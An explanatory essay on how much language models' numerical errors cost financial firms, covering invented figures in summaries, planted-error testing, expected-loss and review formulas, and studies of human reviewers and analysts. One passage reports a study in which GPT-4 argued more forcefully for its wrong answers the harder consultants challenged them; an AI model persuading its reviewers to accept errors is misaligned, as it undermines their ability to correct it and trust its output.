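Li and Liu tested a small open model, Mistral 7B, and versions of it with further training by having each summarize 240 financial texts. The original model invented overt amounts in 5.4% of its summaries. A version trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing did so in 82.5%, and one also trained on questions and answers about finance and 2,000 examples of calculations did so in 90.8% (the abstract gives 98%). Covert explicit figures appeared in 45.8% of that last model's summaries and implicit claims in 13.3%, though the implicit rate may be low partly because such claims are hard to spot.

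They also tested whether the amount of training was to blame by training a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, matching the largest model's total. It had a rate of 64.6%. This suggests the kind of training mattered more than the quantity, although that version also tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, which left less room for invention. The calculation examples had taught the model to produce numbers but not when to leave them out. On texts that contained no absolute amounts, the further-trained models invented one in 90% to 100% of summaries, compared with 0.8% for the original.

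Mistral 7B is small and old, so a bank that buys a leading general model may never see rates like these. They matter more to a firm that wants to train its own small model on financial data, especially because that training may raise the model's scores on calculation benchmarks.

The same invented amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion" or an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million", also appeared in as many as half of the summaries of unrelated companies. A person reading one summary would see nothing odd about the figure, but software that compares summaries across companies would quickly find the repetition.

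Searching the source for each figure is less useful on the covenant check, because neither the wrong earnings figure, 92, nor the correct one, 100, appears in any of the borrower's filings. The search would flag both.

### Measuring the checks by planting errors

Several imperfect checks may not add up to a good one, because they are not independent and can miss the same errors. If four checks each caught half of all errors independently, only one error in 16 would get past all of them. But a model that always doubles the half-year earnings will repeat the error in every run, may state high confidence, and will pass the arithmetic check, the accounting identities and the comparison with tagged filings. Each of these checks could catch half of all errors and still miss this one every time.

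A lender can measure the combined effect by planting errors, as He and colleagues did to test their models. It could take old covenant files with known answers, insert the mistakes it worries about (the doubled half-year, last year's earnings, the wrong definition of EBITDA), and count how many its checks flag. It should also run correct files to count false alarms. If it plants 100 errors and the checks catch them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 3% of errors of those kinds. This gives the lender a value for d, but only for the kinds of mistakes it planted.

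## What a wrong number costs

Planting errors gives a lender an estimate of how many mistakes slip past its checks, but not of the damage they do. Accuracy doesn't help with that either, because it counts every wrong answer the same. The expected loss per case takes cost into account. For each type of error i, it multiplies the probability pᵢ by the cost Lᵢ and then adds up the results:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

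Suppose a model that sorts expense receipts is right 95% of the time, and each error costs $10 to fix. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $10, or $0.50 a case. Now suppose a model that checks covenants is right 99% of the time, but each error costs $20,000. Its expected loss is $200 a case, 400 times as much, even though it makes a fifth as many errors.

### Putting a price on an error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as what an organisation would pay to avoid it. They suggest about $1 for an error by a shopping site's search engine and more than $100 for an error in medical notes. For a wrong diagnosis, they start from an average malpractice payout of roughly $500,000 and estimate that one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a claim, which gives a price of $333 per wrong diagnosis.

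A lender could price a wrong covenant verdict in the same way, but it should be careful about whose losses it counts. The $333 includes only what the error costs the hospital, so it leaves out harm to patients who never sue. A company that a bank wrongly declares in breach may lose suppliers or pay more interest, and little of that appears as a loss in the bank's accounts. The bank may even earn income from the error, since borrowers often pay a fee to have a breach waived.

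A rough estimate of what an error costs is enough to choose a model. If an error costs $10,000, one extra percentage point of accuracy is worth $100 a case, while the cheap and expensive models on Finance Agent differ by a few dollars a question. Zellinger and Thomson similarly found that, if waiting time didn't matter, the more expensive reasoning models were the better choice for hard mathematics questions once an error cost more than one cent.

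### Equal accuracy, unequal damage

Two models with the same error rate can make errors of very different severity. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions, some of them traps, to 21 open models and had other models score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). Human raters checked a sample. Wang then fitted a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b × m

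N is the number of errors of severity m or worse, and a small b means severe errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. Among the more serious errors, therefore, about 22% of DeepSeek's errors at or above a given severity are at least one point more severe, compared with about 8% of Ministral's.

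The ranking of models by b is fragile. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the old one. The study's failed forecast is more useful to a bank. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, and 17 of the 21 models made more than predicted. A pilot that finds only minor errors on easy files is therefore weak evidence that the model will be safe on hard ones.

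Models also differ in how often they answer when they should decline. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines 7,500 answerable questions with 7,500 unanswerable ones and gives each question its own penalty for error. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L and a needless refusal loses C. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But Gemini declined 92% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 62% for Sol, and scored higher overall, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

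I would not pick a model for loan files from that ranking. Half the questions have no answer, which is far from true of loan files, and only 150 of the 15,000 come from a financial benchmark. Language models set the costs by comparing questions four at a time, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of human judges. What carries over is the rule for when to answer. If p is the chance of being right, a model should answer when

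p ≥ (L − C) ÷ (1 + L)

Suppose a correct covenant check is worth $50, a wrong one costs $10,000, and passing the file to an analyst costs $40. The model should then answer only when it is at least 99.1% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs only $10, the model should always answer, because even a wrong answer costs less than the analyst.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

A covenant check can miss a real breach or flag one that doesn't exist. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers are in breach. Missing a breach costs the lender $200,000 on average, because it loses the chance to renegotiate while the borrower still has money. A false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time and goodwill. These amounts are invented, but missed breaches commonly cost much more than false alarms.

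| System | Accuracy | False alarms | Missed breaches | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 97% | 28 | 2 | $456 |
| Flags rarely | 97% | 2 | 28 | $5,604 |
| Never flags anyone | 95% | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |

The first two systems have the same accuracy, but one loses twelve times as much as the other. The third scores 95% without doing any work.

With these costs, the lender should flag a borrower whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 2,000 ÷ 202,000, or about 1%. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in comparing customers' names with a reference list. It counts a missed match as a regulatory incident and a false match as an operational cost.

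A false alarm is cheap only if someone investigates it before the bank acts. If the bank cancels a healthy company's credit because of the 4.13 figure, the false alarm may be the more expensive error.

### When review pays for itself

Let e be the error rate and c the cost of reviewing one case, with d, as before, the share of errors caught. Without review, the expected loss is e × L. With review, it is e × (1 − d) × L + c. Review is therefore worth its cost when

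e × d × L > c

Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of cases, a reviewer catches 80% of them, review costs $40 per case and each uncaught error costs the lender $10,000. Review then avoids 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 of losses per case, a net saving of $360. It breaks even at an error rate of $40 ÷ (0.8 × $10,000) = 0.5%, so the lender would save money by skipping review only if the model were more than 99.5% accurate. The best models get only about 92% of FinanceReasoning's hard problems right. The assumed 80% catch rate may also be too high.

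Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule that also allows for mistakes the reviewer adds. If q is the model's chance of being right and r the chance that a case is still wrong after review, review pays when

q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

With r at 1%, the two rules give the same result for a model that errs 5% of the time, because a reviewer who catches 80% of those errors also leaves 1%. The results differ for more accurate models. Under the first rule, the errors left after review shrink as the model improves. If r instead stays at 1% because a tired reviewer sometimes "corrects" a right answer, review stops being worth its cost at 98.6% accuracy, and above 99% it makes the results worse.

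A lender with few reviewers also has to choose which cases they see. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, proves that the best choice is the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review then saves no more than the one before. A 1% chance of a $100,000 error should therefore come before a 10% chance of a $1,000 error, even though the model is less sure about the second case.

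Ahuja measured how much confidence scores can reduce review by running six document tasks through four models, three times each. When a tool gave no confidence figures, reviewers had to check all its output because they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, reviewers could skip about half, and the errors left in the output stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. That limit is too loose for a covenant check. Skipping half the reviews saves $20 a case, but if the skipped half contains errors in 1% of all cases, reviewing it would have avoided an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $80 a case.

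A second model could do the checking more cheaply, but most of the models that He and colleagues tried on a small English test found fewer than half of the planted errors. Suppose a checker costs $1 a case, finds half of the errors and wrongly flags a fifth of the correct cases, and an analyst resolves each flag correctly at a cost of $40. The total is about $10 a case.

| Cost of one error | Net saving, analyst reviews everything | Net saving, model checks first |
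|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$40 | −$9 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $15 |
| $10,000 | $360 | $240 |

Under these assumptions, the mediocre checker is the better choice when an error costs between about $400 and $2,000. Above that, the errors it misses cost more than the analyst's time.

The rule reflects the bank's interests, but a reviewer may weigh the decision to check differently, because the reviewer spends time checking and doesn't bear the loss from a wrong number. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. In the model, a small improvement in the AI can make a worker abruptly stop checking. A bank that upgrades its AI could therefore lose most of its review without changing any policy.

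### Small errors that are material

Accountants call an error material if it is large or important enough to change a reasonable user's decision. Many companies and auditors used to treat anything below 5% as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a first step but rejects it as a sufficient test. It lists ways a smaller error may be material, such as by turning a loss into a profit, hiding a change in a trend or affecting compliance with a loan covenant.

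The borrower with debt of 380 million and earnings of 100 million would pass the covenant test unless someone understated its earnings by 5% or more. If its earnings were 96 million, its ratio would be 3.96, and an understatement of just 2% would push it to 4.04, a false breach. A borrower with debt of 200 million and earnings of 100 million would pass even if someone understated its earnings by 20%. A benchmark that accepts answers within a fixed percentage of the reference doesn't account for how close each borrower is to the threshold. A lender can account for this by sending every file near the threshold to an analyst.

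The staff also want companies to judge errors one by one and together, and they don't allow one error to excuse another. Overstated revenue is still a material error even if overstated expenses cancel it out in the profit figure. A benchmark that marks only the final number would give full credit to an answer with both errors.

In 2006 the staff issued Bulletin No. 108, on errors that build up over several years. If a company overstates an asset by a further 1 million each year for five years, its profit in the fifth year is wrong by 1 million and its balance sheet is wrong by 5 million. The company has to consider both figures. A model that misclassifies the same item every quarter could easily produce this kind of error.

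The bulletins are staff interpretations for companies that report to the SEC, and they do not cover a lender's internal ratio. But in the 1999 bulletin, the staff argue that leaving a misstatement uncorrected is unlikely to be reasonable when fixing it costs little, and that argument applies to any known model error.

### Two errors with a known bill

Calculation errors cost financial firms a great deal of money long before they used language models. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of borrowers. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report partly blamed a spreadsheet that calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a given period.

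One step in the spreadsheet measured how far a rate had moved. The formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. The error halved every measured movement and made the portfolio look safer than it was. For a rate that rises from 2% to 3%, the right answer is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 1 ÷ 5 = 20%.

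The traders' positions caused the $6 billion loss, and nobody can say how much smaller it would have been if that formula had produced the right risk figure. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* also points to a change in the bank's value-at-risk model during the period of the losses. An error that lowers the reported risk is hard to catch, since traders who want to hold a large position have little reason to question it.

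AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager, chose investments with a computer model. A coding error, which entered the model in April 2007 according to CBS News, disabled one of its main components for managing risk. According to the SEC (2011), co-founder Barr Rosenberg learned of the error in June 2009 and told colleagues to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately. Clients, some of whom had complained about poor performance, learned of it in April 2010.

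An error in AXA Rosenberg's investment model lost clients $217 million, which the firm repaid. The firm and its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, also paid $27.5 million in penalties, and Rosenberg accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. These were the first enforcement actions over an error in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*. Concealment of the error was much to blame, so the case is a poor guide to the cost of an honest mistake. It does show why L, the cost of an error, is hard to estimate in advance, since the same line of code would have cost much less if someone had found and corrected it in its first month.

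### What language models' errors have cost so far

Public reports of language model errors describe embarrassment but rarely give financial losses. In June 2026 the brokerage Founder Securities published a note on Chinese property that described a government meeting on 7 June 2026 and its plans for the housing market. 经济参考报 (2026), in *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理*, checked the government's website and found that no such meeting took place that day and that the wording came from a meeting held on 7 June 2024. People in the industry suspect an AI tool caused the error, but nobody has established the cause, and the newspaper reported no investor losses.

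In the same month, the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations, including the bank UBS, said its claims about them were untrue. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, blamed AI hallucinations. The known consequences are the withdrawal and some damage to KPMG's reputation. Because the report was about technology, the case is at best indirect evidence about calculations.

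A much larger number comes from a Macabacus press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026). Macabacus sells software for financial models and documents, so it benefits from worry about such errors. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, presented the finding as a claim about firms, but the survey asked individuals what they believed, and several may have had the same error or employer in mind. The survey is decent evidence that such errors are common, but it doesn't show what they cost.

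The errors that become public are the ones outsiders can check. UBS can check a claim about its own business, and anyone can look up a government meeting. Outsiders don't see a wrong debt ratio in a credit file, so the lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that losses are small.

### The same error at many firms

Large loans often have many lenders. Suppose ten of them check the same covenant with software that wrongly reports a breach 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly report a breach is 0.02¹⁰, or practically zero. If all ten use the same model and it always gives them the same answer, the chance is 2%.

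On average 0.2 lenders are wrong in both cases, so no lender would notice a difference in its own expected loss, but the difference matters to the borrower. If one lender is wrong, the company can show its accounts to the other nine, but if all ten are wrong, it may have nowhere left to borrow. The harm from an error therefore depends on how many other firms make it at the same time, which a single bank can't see from its own files.

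Real firms would not always get identical answers. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) describes a study in which Gemini 3.1 Flash read reports from the 100 largest American companies and recommended buying, holding or selling each share. When the researchers ran it again on the same text, the recommendation changed in about 11% of cases for quarterly reports and 9% for earnings calls. That is a lot of noise for one investor, but two firms using this model with the same instructions would still agree about nine times in ten, whether the recommendation was good or bad. With different instructions and data, they would agree less often.

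In an October 2025 report on monitoring AI's risks to the financial system, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, used generative AI as a case study of dependence on a few suppliers.

### Where errors are cheap

In many financial uses of language models, errors cost little, which is a good argument for deploying them there. A model might sort incoming documents, draft an internal summary or find a clause that an analyst is about to read anyway. If an error costs $10, a $40 review would cost more than it saved even if every answer were wrong. A tool with 90% accuracy would lose $1 a case on average, so it would be worth having if it saved an analyst two or three minutes. Insisting on 99.5% accuracy for these tasks would waste money.

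Checking can also be quick even when errors are expensive. In Ahuja's tests, every model copied the required fields out of fund documents without a mistake. The documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, but an analyst can compare a copied fee with the original in seconds, so the tool is worth using even if someone reviews everything. The models were right only about 80% of the time when reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions, and checking that work means redoing most of it.

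The cost of an error depends on how the figure is used, and a figure produced for one purpose may be reused for another. If a model copies half-year earnings of 46 million as 64 million for an internal chart, the mistake may cost $10. If a colleague then uses the number from the chart in a covenant check, it could hide a breach. A bank that leaves figures unreviewed because errors in them are cheap has to keep those figures out of decisions where an error would be expensive, for instance by labelling them and having the covenant software reject them.

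Volume also matters, since an error that costs 50 cents a case costs $5 million over ten million cases. An error can be reversed only once somebody notices it and is willing to fix it. A line of code is about as easy to reverse as anything in finance, but AXA Rosenberg's clients lost money for years because of a faulty one.

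## Human reviewers and human analysts as the standard

Banks usually plan to have a person check a language model's output, so that the model's errors don't matter. When critics point out that reviewers miss errors, supporters often reply that analysts make mistakes too, so a model that errs no more often than they do is good enough. Both arguments support the premise that the benefit outweighs the harm from the remaining errors, and both depend on how well people do the reviewing and the analysis.

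### What review leaves behind

Residual error is the share of cases that are still wrong after a person has checked the model's output. If the model gets a share e of cases wrong and reviewers miss a share 1 − d of those errors, then

residual error = e × (1 − d)

The review rule in the last section was based on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors. Review improves on current practice only if the error rate after review is below h, the error rate of an analyst working without the model. That requires d > 1 − h ÷ e. The last column of the table uses 3% for h as an assumption.

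| Model's error rate | Left if reviewers catch 80% | Left if reviewers catch 27% | Catch rate needed to match an unaided analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 70% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | None |

An analyst who catches 27% of the errors made by a model with a 5% error rate ends up with more wrong answers than an analyst who works without the model. This calculation also leaves out the errors that reviewers add.

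### Wrong answers that look right

The 27% comes from an experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People answered reasoning questions, some with access to an AI assistant that was wrong about half the time. Those with the assistant scored 25 points higher than those without it when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to a summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026). The Evidence-Based Investor reports that people accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers. They questioned the other 27%, but reached the right answer themselves in only about one case in five. Access to the assistant also raised their confidence by 11.7 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

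These were general reasoning questions, so the 27% is not an estimate for credit analysts, who have the filings and know the subject. The follow-up studies are more useful to a bank because they tested two common remedies. The first was giving people more time, but wrong answers from the assistant lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. The second was paying for right answers and giving feedback, which raised scores, but wrong answers still lowered them.

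A second experiment used questions that the assistant, Step 3.5 Flash, usually got wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI got 27% right and said they didn't know in 44% of cases. With AI, those figures fell to 9% and 3%, and paying participants raised them only to 16% and 8%. No bank would buy a model that is usually wrong, but the drop in people saying they didn't know matters because a reviewer who says "I don't know" passes the file to someone who might know the answer.

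Neither experiment resembles the review of a good model, where errors are rare. If a model errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who checks 100 files has a 37% chance of seeing no errors. Reviewers therefore get little practice at spotting them. Rare errors also make each alarm less likely to be right. *FormaFin* (2026) describes an automatic checker in which a small model turns a contract clause into a formula, and software compares the formula's result with another language model's answer. The checker caught 95.6% of a leading commercial model's errors and wrongly flagged about 5% of its correct answers. If the model being checked errs once in 100 cases, the checker raises about six flags per 100 answers, and only one of them is a real error.

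The checker does better on the 92% of clauses for which two separately produced formulas provably agree. There it wrongly flags at most 0.8% of right answers, so more than half of its flags would point to real errors. Mistral-7B, a very weak model, got only 24.1% of the questions right, yet 99.0% of the answers that the checker accepted from it were correct, though the checker sends about three quarters of Mistral's answers back to a person.

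Errors are also easy to miss in long documents. *FinVerify* (2026) points out that even when investment memos have a low error rate per claim, many of them can contain a claim that official disclosures contradict. If each memo made 60 claims and each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, 45% of memos would contain at least one error. If a memo contained a single wrong claim, a reviewer who spot-checked ten of the 60 would find it only one time in six.

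Reviewers might try to compensate by questioning the model, but that can backfire. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that, in a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, the harder they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended those answers. A lender's analyst who asks the model why it used earnings of 92 may therefore get a persuasive case for 92, so it would be safer to open the filings.

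### Loan officers and auditors with machine advice

Most experiments in lending use statistical risk scores rather than language models, but the participants are often professionals. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) randomly assigned 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to five groups. All of them reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's score for each applicant, and the other three saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

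The group that saw a yes-or-no signal based on a 50% threshold was six points more accurate than the group without AI and four points more accurate than the group that saw the full score. The full score therefore improved accuracy by only about two points, although it contains more information. The four-point gain closed 40% of the gap to ideal use of the information, so the group with the full score was about ten points short of the ideal. In this experiment the applications contained no useful information that the score didn't already reflect, so the ideal was roughly to follow the AI. Professionals with the yes-or-no signal still did about six points worse than the AI would have done alone.

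Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the same question using real loans. At a Chinese lender to small businesses, an AI system recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate, and then a loan officer interviews the applicant and decides. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes lowered profit on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they raised it in 52% of cases. Officers did worse on complex applications, during peak hours and in the half hour before dinner, though the effects of fatigue were small. They did better when they used information that the system couldn't easily measure, such as whether the borrower's family would help.

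The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officers. It covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the bad applicants whom the system recommended and the officers turned down. A regulatory cap on interest rates had also made the system reject too many applicants, and the company brought people back partly to approve more of them. The system had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans that officers approved.

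Other lending studies found clearer benefits. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) randomly gave half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score, and those lenders made better decisions. In a field experiment that Tian Lu describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan evaluators made a small number of corrections that improved on an already highly accurate algorithm. Evaluators who could see the factors behind a recommendation did not override it much more often, but they chose the right cases, typically those where the factors contradicted each other. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

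A reviewer of the covenant check would need something similar, such as the dates of the earnings figure next to the ratio of 4.13. But people may not look at the reasons they are offered. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white applicants.

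Warnings may not help either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources choose between pairs of applicants. One group received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Another group received advice from a fair AI. Both groups followed the advice in about 55% of cases, as Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary. That is only slightly more often than a coin toss would agree with it, so the professionals did not follow the advice blindly, but they also did not adjust their reliance to its quality.

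Reviewers can also reject good advice. In an auditing experiment that the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes, a specialist told auditors that a client's proposed discount rate, which would affect the value of its assets, was aggressive. The advice was the same in every version, but the specialist's reliance on AI varied. Auditors who feel insecure about their own AI skills give less weight to AI-based advice even when it is good, according to Gies College of Business (2026). In a covenant check, this would mean replacing a correct 3.8 with the reviewer's own incorrect figure.

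In the loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people decided on each application alone, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. A bank could do the same using old files with known answers, and count how often analysts switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's advice, and how often they switched from wrong to right.

### Ten months of supervised stock picks

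*Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, offers some of the most direct evidence on supervised language models in finance. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. Each month, they simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

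The researchers used three methods. The simple prompt just asked for scores. The structured prompt specified twelve financial measures and their weights. In the supervised version, a person reviewed the structured answer and had the model correct its mistakes over several rounds. These are averages across the four models:

| Method | Monthly return above the index | Shares correctly predicted to beat or trail the index |
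|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that language models can beat the market but need substantial human oversight. Their evidence is stronger for human guidance through better prompts than for human review. Better prompts account for about 70% of the improvement in returns. Review added 0.8 points a month, but the share of correct predictions fell slightly. With only ten months of data, the average returns for better prompts with and without review are each uncertain by more than a point, so the gain from review could easily be luck. Reviews also sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month, so reviewers could have known how the market had moved, while the models had to ignore later information.

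Company filings seem to have partly substituted for human review. In the published results, averaged across ChatGPT and Perplexity, adding filings raised the monthly excess return from −0.1% to 1.8% with the simple prompt, but with human review the return fell from about 3.3% to 2.9%.

The errors that reviewers had to correct are more informative than the returns. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for the Spanish company Amadeus IT. Another calculated a weighted score as 0.71 when the right answer was 0.56. Sometimes a model acknowledged an error and then kept using the wrong figure. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the danger a "fluency trap", because a coherent explanation makes a wrong number look right. They saw fewer such failures in later versions of the models but give no error rates, so the study can't show how many errors the reviewers missed. It also doesn't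 include a portfolio that people picked without a model, so it doesn't test whether the models improved on human analysts.

### The argument that people err too

The case for matching human performance seems reasonable, and it has three premises:

1. Analysts working without the model make errors at some rate, and the bank already accepts that rate.
2. On the same work, the model errs no more often.
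3. An error by the model does no more harm than an error by an analyst.

If all three hold, replacing the analyst does not make the bank's decisions worse. The bank also saves money and time.

The first premise is true, but few banks know their own error rate. On the benchmarks described earlier, people got between 83% and 92% of the answers right and found fewer than half of the planted reasoning errors. They were answering test questions, though, and the benchmark answers they disagreed with were sometimes wrong. For people at work, He and colleagues cite a Gartner survey in which 18% of financial practitioners make errors. Everyone makes some errors, so this figure can't be used to estimate the share of numbers that are wrong. JPMorgan's risk spreadsheet shows that a human formula error can go uncorrected in a large bank, but one case doesn't establish how often that happens.

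A lender could measure its own analysts' error rate by having a second analyst redo 300 closed covenant files without seeing the first answers. If 3% of the original answers turned out to be wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. That estimate is rough, but much better than assuming that the analysts are nearly perfect or so careless that any model would be an improvement.

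Some evidence on the second premise favours machines. Chen, Cheng and colleagues cite two studies, one of small-business loans and one of car loans, in which statistical models outperformed human lenders. For language models, supporters often cite a study of company earnings.

### GPT-4 against the analysts

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. They removed the company's name and replaced the years with labels such as "t" and "t − 1". On 39,533 sets of accounts from 1983 to 2021, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time when the prompt took it through an analyst's usual steps, and 52% of the time with a simple prompt. The median forecast of professional analysts in the month after the accounts were published was right 53%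 of the time.

One objection is that GPT-4 Turbo's training data, which ran to April 2023, may have included what happened to these companies. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. Kim and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could not guess the company or the year from the anonymous accounts, did not do unusually well in crisis years, and did about as well on 2023 earnings, which came after its training data.

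Those are good replies, and the 2023 test is the best, although its sample was smaller. Later work shows why anonymity alone is not enough. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises experiments in which models still recalled past economic and financial values after details were masked or the models were told to ignore information from after the historical date. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* tests for the problem with events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied, such as an election winner from a candidate's biography. If a model predicts them too well, the outcomes were probably in its training data. The tests found look-ahead bias in the election predictions and in risk predictions from company earnings calls.

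*Caution Ahead* (2023) argues that much of language models' apparent superiority in finance comes from look-ahead bias and other artefacts. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a framework that found much of the excess return in trading disappeared after controlling for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias, which comes from testing only on companies that survived.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, tried to reproduce the earnings result on newer data and got the opposite ranking.

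| | Kim and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1983–2021 | Two years centred on April 2023 |
| Cases | 39,533 company-years | 7,114 earnings releases |
| What GPT-4 Turbo saw | Anonymous accounts | Text of the release and accounts |
| GPT-4 Turbo right on direction | 60% | 47.7% |
| Analysts right on direction | 53% | 71.1% |

When Li and colleagues worked out the direction from GPT-4's numerical forecasts instead of asking for it, the model scored 49.3%, about the same as a coin toss. Its average confidence in these forecasts was about 0.69 and did not systematically fall for releases after its training data ended, although its errors grew.

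This doesn't prove that Kim and colleagues' result came from memory. On average, GPT-4 trailed analysts by only slightly less before the April 2023 cutoff than after it. That is a weak test, though, because many forecasts made before the cutoff were of earnings reported after it. The two studies also used different tasks and information. The most striking difference is that analysts scored 18 points higher in the second study. A model that scored 60% would have beaten the analysts in one study and lost badly in the other, so "better than human analysts" means different things when the cases differ.

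GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones may forecast better. But the second premise still needs to be tested on outcomes the model cannot have seen, as with the CNMV's live predictions, and on the relevant task, because forecasting accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on covenant checks. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time may be useful, since nobody can know next year's earnings, but a lender who got 40% of its covenant ratios wrong would be in serious trouble.

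### Accountants who use AI at work

The best evidence of benefit comes from people working with AI rather than competing against it. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and about 8.5% of accountants' time moved away from routine data entry. Firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days faster, according to CFO Dive.

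These gains are large and came from real work, but some of them may reflect who adopts AI, since busier or more capable accountants may try it first. The survey sample was also narrow. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out that, apart from nine accountants at a partner firm, almost all the respondents already used the partner's software.

Supporting more clients does not necessarily mean making fewer errors. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence fell, but juniors often accepted its output even when the software flagged it as uncertain. The school describes this as early evidence that AI errors may be getting through human review.

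Dreyfuss and Hoong seem to contradict this, because the less experienced loan specialists in their experiment gained more from AI. The results probably differ because the AI tools did. The risk score in the experiment was better than any specialist's own judgement, so deferring to it was wise. The accounting software sometimes had low confidence in its output, and someone then needed the expertise to correct it. An inexperienced reviewer is therefore a reasonable choice only when the model needs little correcting.

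Speed is the other main benefit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 drafted financial models about 20 times as fast as human analysts, according to *FrontierFinance* (2026). At that rate, an assignment that takes a person 27 hours would have a first draft in under an hour and a half, leaving plenty of time for checking. But the drafts occasionally contained invented values among valid results, and these were hard to detect without detailed inspection. If the bank spends the saved hours on more assignments instead of checking the drafts, it loses the review needed to catch the invented values.

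### Errors of another kind

The third premise, that a model's error does no more harm than an analyst's, is the weakest. An analyst who covers Spanish shares is unlikely to use the accounts of a German company with a similar name. Analysts also tend to be unsure about the hard parts of their work, and colleagues can hear them hesitate. A model may get something easy wrong and write it in the same confident prose it uses for everything else, so reviewers who learned by checking junior colleagues' work may look in the wrong places.

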